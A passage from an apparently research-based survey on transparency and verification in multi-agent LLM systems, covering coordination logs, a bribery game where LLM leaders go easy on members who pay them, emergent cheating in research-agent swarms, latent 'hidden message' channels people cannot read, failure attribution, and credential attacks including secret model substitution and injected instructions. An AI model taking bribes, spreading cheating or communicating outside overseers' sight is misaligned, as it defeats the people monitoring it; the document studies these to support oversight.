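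Developers may do more than they publish. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index is therefore good evidence of what outsiders could learn at the end of 2025, but weaker evidence of what developers knew.

### What builders want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer.

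The builders disagreed about what transparency is and whom it should serve. Some wanted it mainly for themselves. One wanted to know what information an agent had each time it made a decision, because errors could enter at that point. Another thought it was too early to offer users much transparency. Others wanted to show users what a system cannot do, or to present the agents' exchanges as a group chat or a flow diagram. Those concerned with compliance wanted records of how the system used data and reached its answers.

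Naik and colleagues sort these wishes into transparency for developers, for users and for governance, and warn that the three can conflict. A full log may overwhelm a user, while a summary that suits the user may omit what an auditor needs. Such a summary could easily leave out a hierarchy among the agents. For example, "The team chose supplier B" is accurate even if one agent chose and eight gave way.

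The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant. Businesses need transparency to trust a system enough to rely on it, but they first want proof that it works, so transparency is seldom a priority at the start. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. If so, disadvantages like Celine's are the least likely to prompt anyone to look, because nothing appears to have gone wrong.

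The study had thirteen participants, all from one company, so it cannot show how common these views are. Its evidence about what users need comes from people who build the systems, and ordinary users might give different answers.

### Disclosing how agents coordinate

Most of the tools that these builders described would explain what a system did and why. Jeremiah Bohr argues that such explanations address the wrong problem when the outcome comes from coordination among machines. An interface may then give people the impression of control while no one can effectively control how the agents coordinate. Bohr proposes "coordination transparency", which consists of logs of the agents' interactions, live monitoring of how they coordinate, hooks that let people intervene, and boundary conditions.

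In the previous section's example of two petrol stations, each program could give a sensible reason for every price it sets, but a joint log would show that B raises its price within an hour whenever A does. A hook might let a regulator suspend automatic pricing, and a boundary might limit how often prices can rise. The hook and the boundary go beyond disclosure because they give someone the power to act on what the log shows.

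A joint log can be fairly simple. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups in which each agent cast a vote every round and sent it to two others with a short message. For each pair of agents, they calculated:

agreement rate from A to B = times B's next vote matched the vote A had sent ÷ times A contacted B

They used this rate to look for factions, but comparing it in each direction between two agents could also help reveal a leader. If B adopts A's position after nine of ten messages and A adopts B's after two of ten, A probably has more influence. The calculation requires only the votes and the recipients of each message, so it works even when nobody can interpret the messages. But it can mislead if B would have voted that way anyway or if both agents follow a third.

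Someone also has to be able to collect the log. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. Where one organisation runs every agent, it can record everything. Where several organisations deploy agents under common rules, they have to agree on what to record. On the open internet, no central authority can require a record. An assessor is therefore likely to see least where strangers' agents meet, which is also where a principal knows least about the other side.

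### Why agents might benefit from seeing each other's code

Disclosure to the agents themselves can change how they behave. The most striking theoretical case comes from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Suppose two players in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code. The payoffs are the ones used earlier, with 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Both players submit this program:

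*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two copies have the same text, so both cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so cooperation is stable, which it normally is not in this game.

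The division can still be unfair. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent, which in this game is 1 point. The shared program could have the second player always cooperate and the first cooperate with probability 7/11. The first would then average 3.73 points and the second 1.91, the same division that the extortioner in the earlier section obtained. The second player would still lose by switching, since it would then get at most 1 point.

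Cooperation that depends on agents having identical code is fragile, because one extra space in the code makes them defect. For LLM agents, reading a model's weights does not reveal what it will do. An agent would also need proof that the code it reads is the code the other agent is running.

Disclosure works in Tennenholtz's game because the code shows how a program will respond, and that response includes a penalty for anyone who departs from the arrangement. A record of past behaviour does not guarantee how an agent will respond next, or that it will penalise a departure.

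### The bribery game

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested what such a record does. They ran 4,320 games in which five players each received 10 points in each of 15 rounds. Players could keep their points or contribute them to a common project. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others. In some games, players could also send each other points with a private note. A player's payoff for each round was:

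payoff = 10 − own contribution + ρ × everyone's contributions − payments made + payments received − fine

The researchers set ρ to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.5, a player who contributes a point loses half a point overall but raises the group's total by 1.5. Each player therefore does best by contributing nothing (free riding), unless the leader's fines outweigh the gain. Fines leave the game, so heavy fines can reduce the group's total by more than the extra contributions add.

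All the players in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Every player had instructions to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and others to put the group first if the two goals conflicted.

Luna's leaders were more lenient with free riders who offered them payments. Without disclosure, leaders pursuing only their own earnings fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group first fined them 2.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Members chose whether to offer, so those who did may have differed in other ways, but without disclosure the same leniency appeared at every level of contribution. The rules did not require this leniency, since a leader could accept a payment and still impose a fine.

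Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the leader never fines members who contribute everything. A member who contributes 10 points then loses 5 overall, while a free rider loses 7.7 in fines, so contributing is the better choice. But a free rider who pays the leader 1 point and is fined 1.8 loses only 2.8, so a small bribe is enough to make free riding the better choice.

Haiku's members hardly ever offered bribes, and its leaders generally did not reward them, but the leaders calibrated fines poorly. When private payments became possible, Haiku leaders who pursued only their own earnings fined members more despite receiving few bribe offers, and group earnings fell by 11.5%.

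Baltaji and Varshney then disclosed every player's past contributions, all offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines, but kept the notes private. They also ran games in which one member was an adversary that contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. This table shows how disclosure changed group earnings when payments were possible. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

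| Model | Leader's goal | Effect of disclosure, no adversary | Effect of disclosure, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
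| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group earnings first | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

The evidence of harm is much stronger with an adversary. After a standard correction for making twelve comparisons, four of the five significant results with an adversary would remain significant, but neither of the two without one would. The 9.1% gain was also from a low base, since those members had been contributing less than 2 of their 10 points.

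When players could not make private payments, Luna groups earned 1% to 6% more on average with disclosure than without it. Disclosure seems to become harmful when the record contains misconduct that goes unpunished.

### Seeing misconduct without being able to punish it

Ordinary members in the bribery game could see the adversary contribute nothing, bribe the leader and receive only a small fine. They could not fine the adversary themselves, overrule the leader or elect a new one. Apart from offering their own bribes, their main response was to stop contributing. With ρ at 0.5, a member that withholds 10 points gains 5, and each of the other four players loses 5. Only one of those four is the adversary, and it follows a fixed script, so withholding hurts the remaining contributors without changing the adversary's behaviour.

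Members who see the record may cooperate less because they conclude that others are not contributing, or because they learn that bribery works. Luna's members seem to have learned that bribery works. Even without an adversary, disclosure tripled or quadrupled their offers to leaders. When a member's offer to a self-interested leader went unpunished, the member kept paying and free riding 94% of the time with disclosure and 75% without. But under leaders told to put the group first, disclosure lowered that rate from 83% to 63%.

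Haiku members seldom bribed anyone, but under two of the three kinds of leader they contributed less when they could see the adversary's record. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing a free rider may be enough to lower contributions, even if the leader punishes the free rider. Their experiment disclosed the members' contributions and the leader's decisions together, so it cannot separate the effects of seeing each.

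This account implies that disclosure should work better when someone acts on it. Luna's members did raise their contributions after a leader refused their payment, by 1.2 to 2.9 points in the next round without disclosure and by 2.6 to 3.2 with it. Baltaji and Varshney also cite an experiment by Seyedin and colleagues in which leaders had to win elections, and full disclosure of the group's results made leaders keep their promises.

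*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) examines a swarm of research agents. According to Baltaji and Varshney, channels that every agent could read helped cheating spread from one agent to another, but also let honest agents detect the fraud, organise resistance and enforce norms. Unlike the members in the bribery game, these agents could act on what they saw.

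### Revealing which model an agent runs on

Users and assessors need model names to detect unequal treatment, but showing the names to the agents can divide them. In one game that Del Giudice and colleagues ran, 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families had up to 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In another, agents voted to remove members until only a few remained. The group succeeded or failed together, and no agent gained by favouring its own family.

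The researchers scored how closely the groups' internal factions matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Without labels showing each agent's model family, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. When agents could see everyone's label, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.76. When the researchers shuffled the labels, factions formed around the false labels, with scores from 0.18 to 0.69. The agents were therefore responding to the labels rather than to similarities between models.

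These divisions hurt performance. Groups with accurate labels took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The games may exaggerate the problem, because no candidate was better than another and a label was one of the few things agents could use to choose. In work where some models are more reliable, hiding their names could hide useful information. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing agents only the capabilities that matter for the task, while the orchestrator keeps the model names for debugging and accountability.

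Hiding model names would not prevent pecking orders, which require only that agents can recognise one another.

### Revealing what each side stands to gain

Information about payoffs can help agents find a good deal, but it can also help one of them take most of the gains. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects in ten models, mostly by having copies of the same model deal with one another. Under coarse disclosure, agents learned only general facts, such as how the other side ranked the goods or whether a profitable price existed. Under full disclosure, they learned the other side's exact values or costs.

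In a simple exchange of two goods, full disclosure lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With full disclosure, Sol's agents made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the other side's by more. In markets that gave the second agent more opportunity to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and cut the first agent's by 22.5. Exact values were more useful in more complex exchanges. With ten goods, they increased total gains for nine of the ten models.

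Full disclosure did the most damage in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously and could not revise it. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and the item is worth $80 to a buyer. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for $75 and the buyer may offer $45. Each would have accepted the other's price, but the offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade and a $40 gain is lost. With full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's realised gains fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97% to 62%.

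In bargaining over a single item, exact information strengthened whoever moved first. With one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer got 69% of the gains under coarse disclosure and 97% under full disclosure. The share of sellers who could only reply fell from 27% to less than 1%. An agent that knows the other side's limit can offer just enough to make refusal pointless. With six messages instead of two, the seller's share under full disclosure was 75% when it moved first and 33% when it moved second. Revealing both sides' limits may therefore give the first mover much more power, and a designer can reduce that advantage by allowing more counteroffers.

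Giving the exact values to a third party can avoid some of these losses. In another version of the exchange game, a mediator proposed deals that maximised total gains, and both agents had to accept. Full information then produced nearly the best possible total, although coarse information had worked better in the same markets when the agents bargained directly. But maximising the total does not determine who gets most of it, and two agents that cannot see each other's values cannot easily tell whether the mediator favours one of them.

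## Whether people can understand agents' messages and records

Disclosure helps people only if they can understand what they receive, and the volume of messages alone can make this impossible. In a group of n agents, each can write to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) one-way channels. Ten agents have 90 channels and a hundred have 9,900. If each channel in the larger group carried one 100-word message an hour, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 66 hours to read one hour's messages.

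Many systems use far fewer channels. An orchestrator with 99 workers needs only 198 channels if the workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator. People can also have another LLM read the messages for them. But even someone who had read everything might not know which agents influenced which. Suppose agents A and C both recommend the same supplier, and agent B then drops its own choice and agrees with them, writing that the new supplier delivers faster. B may have followed A, followed C or changed its answer without regard to either. Delivery speed may also have played no part in B's decision.

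### When an agent changes its answer

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, three copies of a small open model answered a question, read one another's responses and answered again. When an agent changed its answer, the researchers went back to the point after it had read the other responses but before it had written any reasoning of its own, and made it answer immediately.

This forced answer already matched the agent's eventual new answer 65.4% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% with Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% with Gemma-4-E4B. For agents that changed their answers while reconsidering alone, the rates were only 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%, respectively. So in about half or more of the changes that followed a discussion, the agent wrote the logged reasoning after its answer was largely settled. That reasoning could easily mislead someone who relied on it to explain the change.

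The reasoning an agent reads affects its choice more than the reasoning it then writes. A message containing only a peer's reasoning shifted Qwen's choice about twice as far as one containing only the peer's answer. Relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own earlier response, without changing a word of it, had an effect 39 to 45 times larger than moving the same text elsewhere in the prompt. A log that keeps each message's text but not the label the receiver saw can therefore omit part of what caused the receiver's choice.

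Looking inside a model helps show how other agents' messages influence it, but a tool can miss some of that influence. LLMs draw on earlier text mainly through a mechanism called attention, and researchers can block attention to a particular message. Blocking attention to other agents' messages removed all of their measured influence in Llama and Gemma but only 80% in Qwen, because most of Qwen's layers carry information forward in another way.

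Influence also changes what agreement is worth as evidence. The researchers calculated how many independent voters three agents amount to:

effective number of voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The three agents count as three voters if they err independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents disagreed at first, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone.

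In shorter, three-round discussions, the majority's accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point from the agents' first vote. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common than among agents that reconsidered alone. Someone who finds three agents agreeing at the end of a long log should therefore give them little more weight than one, and look for the answers they gave before reading each other's messages. All three models were small, and larger ones may stay more independent.

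### Messages without words

When Facebook researchers trained two bargaining bots, they did not reward them for keeping to ordinary English, so the bots' messages drifted into repetitive shorthand. The researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. News reports in 2017 wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

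Those messages consisted of words, but latent communication uses numbers from inside the model instead. An LLM generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Just before picking each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state reflects both the token the model picks and the alternatives it might have chosen, and most of this information doesn't appear in the text.

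*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system that sends these states directly. The sender generates a plan for a task, and the software saves the hidden state behind each token. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales the states for the receiver. The receiver's input is the task in ordinary words, followed by the sender's states between two markers. The receiver processes the states as if they were words and starts to act.

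A receiver has to learn to use such messages. Du and colleagues trained it on mixtures of words and states, and rewarded it for making different predictions when a message came from the wrong task. They tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These are the success rates with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver:

| What the receiver gets | Tasks like those in training | New tasks | Time to produce the message |
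|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% | |
| The plan in words | 64.3% | 62.4% | |
| All the hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 seconds |
| Eight states, untrained sender | 64.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 seconds |
| Eight states, sender trained to compress | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 seconds |

Interlat's gains in accuracy and speed come from different versions. Sending all the states works best but saves no time in producing the message, because the sender must still generate the whole plan. The 24-fold speed-up that Du and colleagues report comes from cutting the message to eight states, and on new tasks those short messages did no better than sending no message. A single agent trained on written plans reached 64.9% on new tasks, half a percentage point below the best version of Interlat. On a set of mathematics problems, that kind of training beat Interlat overall, though Interlat did slightly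 better on the hardest problems.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 methods of latent communication. Some send hidden states, and others send embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter a model. One of these sends an average embedding for many possible next words, weighted by the probability the sender assigns to each. Still other methods send the key-value cache, the intermediate results the model has stored for every token at every layer. The receiver can add this cache to its own and continue as if it had read everything the sender read.

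A cache can be very large, and sending it saves time only if the transfer is quicker than the work it replaces. A two-gigabyte cache takes two seconds to send over a link that carries one gigabyte a second, so sending text would be faster if the receiver could process it in one second.

These methods need access to the models' internal numbers, which companies that sell access to models over the internet rarely provide. Most also need both agents to run on the same model or to have an adapter between them. Latent communication is therefore more likely to appear among one organisation's agents than between a shopper's agent and a merchant's. Liu recommends text wherever agents cross organisational boundaries or people need to review the exchange.

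Du and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot read the states directly and that this makes monitoring harder. Liu suggests sending a short readable statement along with the states, but this helps only if the statement matches the states. Liu also cites recent evidence that checking the visible text can miss tampering with the cache.

### Testing whether an unreadable message matters

An inspector who cannot translate a message can still experiment with it. To test whether the sender's state affects the message, the inspector could, for example, train a simple classifier to predict from the message alone whether the sender had the right answer. The inspector can also remove the message and run the receiver again to see whether the message affects the receiver.

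Passing both tests does not show that the receiver uses what the message contains. A message might help merely by giving the receiver more to compute with, as an irrelevant one might. The inspector can check this by swapping in a message that the same sender produced for another problem. The effect of a message then splits into two parts:

effect of the right message = effect of a message about another problem + extra effect of the right content

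Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran these swaps on a system that passes key-value caches between copies of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. This table shows the effects on accuracy, in percentage points:

| Problems | Model | Right message against none | Message about another problem against none | Extra effect of the right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
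| School arithmetic | 8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School science | 4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| School science | 8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

In the first row, the receiver used the message's content, but the channel had little overall effect because having any message hurt the receiver about as much as the right content helped it. In the fourth row, the channel helped overall, but a message about a different problem helped almost as much as the right one. An inspector who measured only the overall effect would have misjudged both cases.

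Each row uses a small sample of 40 to 100 problems. For the 8B model on competition mathematics, a ten-point gain means a net four more problems solved in a single run. The evidence that content helped is strongest for the 4B model on the two kinds of mathematics, where the confidence intervals exclude zero. Zhang and Emu also describe the classifier test of whether the sender's state shows in the message, but report no figures for it.

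A message that passes the swap test may still add nothing the receiver lacked. Zhang and Emu had the receiver generate its own message using the same amount of computation. On arithmetic with the 4B model, the receiver scored two points lower with the sender's message than with its own, a difference that could be due to chance. In such a case, the sender may have little real influence even though the receiver uses what it sends.

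*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and repeatedly revises all of it instead of writing from left to right. The researchers gave two such agents one supporting fact each for a science question with eight possible answers. The sender's message was its state, compressed into four lists of 128 numbers. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from a question that had a different answer.

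Gazzaev and colleagues also found a way to learn part of what a message meant. In another task, one agent knew which of ten slots to look up and the other held a table of codes. When the researchers changed the code in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time. An inspector can therefore find out which facts a message carries, without translating it, by changing one fact at a time.

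The researchers had trained the channel for each task, which probably explains why its effects were so large. For the science questions, they trained the sender's messages to preserve the answer, so a message may have worked more like a vote for one option than like a supporting fact. The experiment shows that agents can use a hidden channel that people build for them, but it gives no reason to expect them to invent one. Interlat's results may also partly reflect its training. Its success rate with messages from the wrong task fell to about what it was with no message, but training had rewarded the receiver for reacting differently to those messages.

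Swap tests could also reveal a hierarchy. If replacing A's messages often changes B's decisions, but replacing B's messages rarely changes A's decisions, A has more influence over B than the reverse. This test would avoid a problem with the agreement rates in the previous section, which can be high by coincidence. But inspectors must be able to intervene in the system and run it again. Testing 9,900 channels with 100 runs each would take nearly a million runs, so inspectors of a large group would have to choose which channels to test.

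### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

After a team of agents fails, its developers usually want to know which agent was responsible and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could work this out from the logs. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and looked for the decisive error in each, which they defined as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

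Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. At best, LLMs identified the agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the step 14.2% of the time.

Newer models did much better in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave them logs from the same collection and simply asked for the answer. Other researchers have built special methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o trace information backwards from the failure and note where errors entered, spread or disappeared. The method also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, then tries to identify which correction would have saved the run. *Adaptive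 Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one agent to turn the log into a graph of influences and another to explore the graph while checking it against the log.

The short logs in this table come from automatically generated teams and average 9 steps. The long ones come from a hand-built team and average 29 steps.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
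|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Adaptive influence graphs | | 55.2% | | |

Liao and colleagues present their 50.0% as the best step accuracy on the short logs, but the influence graphs had already reached 55.2%. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested only about half of the logs, roughly 63 short and 28 long. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ in step accuracy by one log. Even so, a strong model asked a plain question now does about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model. The strong model still names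 the wrong step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones.

How a log is organised also affects accuracy. The influence graphs raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same underlying model. Such graphs might also help human readers, although these figures are for models.

Some of the errors come from gaps in the logs. Most of the logs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 21% of the failures in that collection cannot be reliably attributed for this reason. They recorded 220 new failures with every prompt, message and tool result. Given only the agents' outputs, an LLM that could search the log found the agent responsible in 54% of cases and the decisive step in 17%. With the complete record, it found the agent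 in 65.9% and the step in 30.3%, so it still missed most of the decisive steps. Letting it rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

People also have to agree on what counts as the cause. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3, and an agent assigned to catch such errors misses it at step 5. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, the research agent is the cause, because correcting step 3 would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until step 5. Identifying the cause is therefore hard partly because people must choose how to assign responsibility, and a company could shift the blame between agents by changing their job descriptions.

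Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models encode more about a failure than appears in their answers. They ran the logs through seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the decisive step from each model's internal numbers. The probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of the short logs, compared with 11% to 24% when the models were asked directly, using the best of three prompts for each model. On the long logs, the probes found it in 18% to 29% and direct questions in 4% to 18%.

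The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. But only the probes, not the models they were compared with, learned from labelled logs. A probe might partly have learned where in a log decisive errors tend to occur, rather than how to read out information the model had computed about the particular failure. A classifier given only each step's position and agent name would show how much of the gap this explains.

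A second experiment further supports the researchers' interpretation. They identified the parts of each model that paid most attention to the decisive step and connected them to the parts that produce its answer. This improved every model's step accuracy, to between 22% and 38% on the short logs. But the researchers used labelled logs to find those parts, so some of the same doubt remains. Small models probably encode more about failures than appears in their answers. Nobody has shown this for the strongest models, because Zheng and colleagues could not inspect the internal numbers of GPT-5.6 or Claude.

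All of these methods also begin with a known failure and look for one agent and one step. They would therefore miss a loss like Celine's, and they might blame a single coder for a fault that the whole sepsis team shared.

### When nobody can read the records any more

The Inca kept records on knotted cords called khipus. Many khipus survive, but the people who knew how to read them are gone. In *The Khipu Problem*, Tallam (2026) argues that organisations could lose the ability to read their AI systems' records in the same way. They might keep every prompt, message and approval but lose the staff, conventions and background knowledge that connected these records.

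Suppose a team of agents rejects a woman's claim for benefits, and she appeals two years later. Tallam distinguishes three problems a reviewer might face, two of which are missing evidence and ambiguous evidence. Evidence is missing if, for example, nobody saved the caseworker's approval. The reviewer then knows what to look for, and can be less confident if it does not turn up. Evidence is ambiguous if the log shows that an agent retrieved the woman's medical letter but not whether the letter affected the decision. That calls for a review in which she can argue her side.

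In the worst case, the evidence is structurally unreadable. Records from a dozen agents survive, but the reviewer cannot tell which entries belong to this claim, whose instructions the agents were following or which action counted as the decision. Tallam argues that the organisation should then not treat the decision as settled. Better still, the software should have blocked or escalated such an important decision when it could not make a readable record of it.

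To prevent this, Tallam wants later readers to be able to find out who made the request, what authority and limits applied, which software ran and what the outcome was. They should also be able to see which evidence the agents used, which they could have used but didn't, and which they couldn't access. Readers should not need to ask anyone who worked there at the time.

Tallam offers a conceptual argument and does not test it on real records. The line between missing and unreadable evidence is also not sharp. In the benefits case, a claim number on every entry would solve much of the problem, so the unreadable record could equally be described as missing an important fact. The distinction is still useful, because an organisation may not notice that it needs the number until someone tries to reconstruct a case. It could find out earlier by giving an outsider the records of an old case and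 asking them to find the facts on Tallam's list.

Latent messages would make such a test much harder to pass. People can still partly read an English message from a retired agent, but a hidden state has little use outside the system that produced it. Interlat's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 4.1% when Du and colleagues removed its adapter. To examine latent messages years later, an organisation would have to keep working copies of the models and adapters along with the messages.

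## What can be verified about agents and their interactions

A record that people can understand may still be false. Suppose Celine wanted to check the sale of her bike without trusting the company that ran the market. She might try to confirm that her agent ran on Opus, that it wrote its logged messages in reply to the messages the log shows, or that no group of buyers' agents could have shut her out of the market. These claims concern which agent is running, what it did, and what the system as a whole can or cannot do, and each needs different evidence.

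Four techniques help with identity and past actions. An agent with a signed credential can prove that it holds a secret key that some authority has vouched for. In hardware attestation, a processor reports which software it has loaded. Replay means running a model again on a recorded input and comparing the outputs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, discusses all four:

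| Technique | What it checks | What the checker must trust | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | The sender holds a key that an accepted authority has vouched for | The authority, and that nobody has stolen the key | About 0.1 milliseconds | What is running behind the key |
| Hardware attestation | The loaded software matches an approved version | The chip's maker and design | Special hardware | Whether the approved software behaves well |
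| Replay | The declared model gives a similar output for the recorded input | The record of the input | A second run of the model | Behaviour on inputs that nobody replays |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole calculation | A registered program generated the output | The cryptography and the registration | About 120 seconds per interaction | Whether the output is any good |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a replay comparison | Two outputs match closely enough | Whoever ran the model again | 0.17 to 0.75 seconds | That the second output came from the declared model |

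The 120 seconds comes from an earlier system called BAID, and Zhou measured the other times.

### Credentials and attestation

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built a system of credentials for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which signs certificates linking its agents to their keys. An organisation that receives a request checks that the signature matches the key, that a recognised authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate is still valid.

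Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. With a shared key, a valid signature shows only that someone with the key sent the request. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) add in *Who Governs the Machine?* that cryptographic checks on the links between agents are rare when agents delegate work to one another.

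Nguyen and Husain tested their system with 14 kinds of attack on simulated universities, using five mostly small or older models. These are the shares of attempts that failed in six of the attacks:

| Attack | No checks | Identity and certificate checks | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials asks for a student's record | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Impostor presents a false certificate | 53% | 100% | 100% |
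| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One university tells another to change its records | 15% | 13% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data mislead an agent | 51% | 52% | 52% |
| Agents combine private data from two offices | 31% | 23% | 32% |

The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks, and from 40% to 80% across the 11 that the researchers ran at every stage. The checks added about 174 microseconds per request and did not reduce success on ordinary tasks.

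The third row shows the main weakness of a credential. The replacement model had the original agent's valid key and did its job normally, so nothing in its behavior revealed the substitution. A company could switch a customer from Opus to Haiku in the same way. To detect this, the full system also compares the running model, its tools and its standing instructions with approved versions.

However, the computer that runs the agent reports which model is running, so the comparison protects an honest company from an intruder who changes its agent but doesn't protect others from a dishonest company. For example, a merchant could falsify the report to pass off a strong bargaining agent as a weak one.

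Hardware attestation is harder to fake. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The shopper has to trust the chip's maker rather than the merchant. Zhou notes that most LLM services that companies use over the internet do not yet have the necessary hardware.

An agent can also gain new abilities while its model stays the same. An agent certified to write and test code might add a web browser from a plug-in store and keep its certificate. Zhou's certificates therefore include a hash of all the agent's tools, so adding or altering a tool makes the certificate unusable until someone approves the change.

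An agent can prove that its model is on an approved list without naming the model, by using a more elaborate kind of signature. Verifying the signature takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as verifying an ordinary certificate but much less time than an LLM takes to reply. Agents could use this to check each other without seeing the model labels that split groups into factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' games.

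### Records and replays

To show what an agent did, an organisation first needs a record that nobody can alter without being detected. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. In Zhou's scheme, the sender and the receiver both sign each entry, and the record stores hashes of the messages instead of the messages. Checking 100,000 entries took 3.5 seconds.

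Nguyen and Husain found that they could not detect the deletion of the latest entries in their log, because the remaining chain was still intact and nothing recorded how long it should be. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also write a false history that passes every check.

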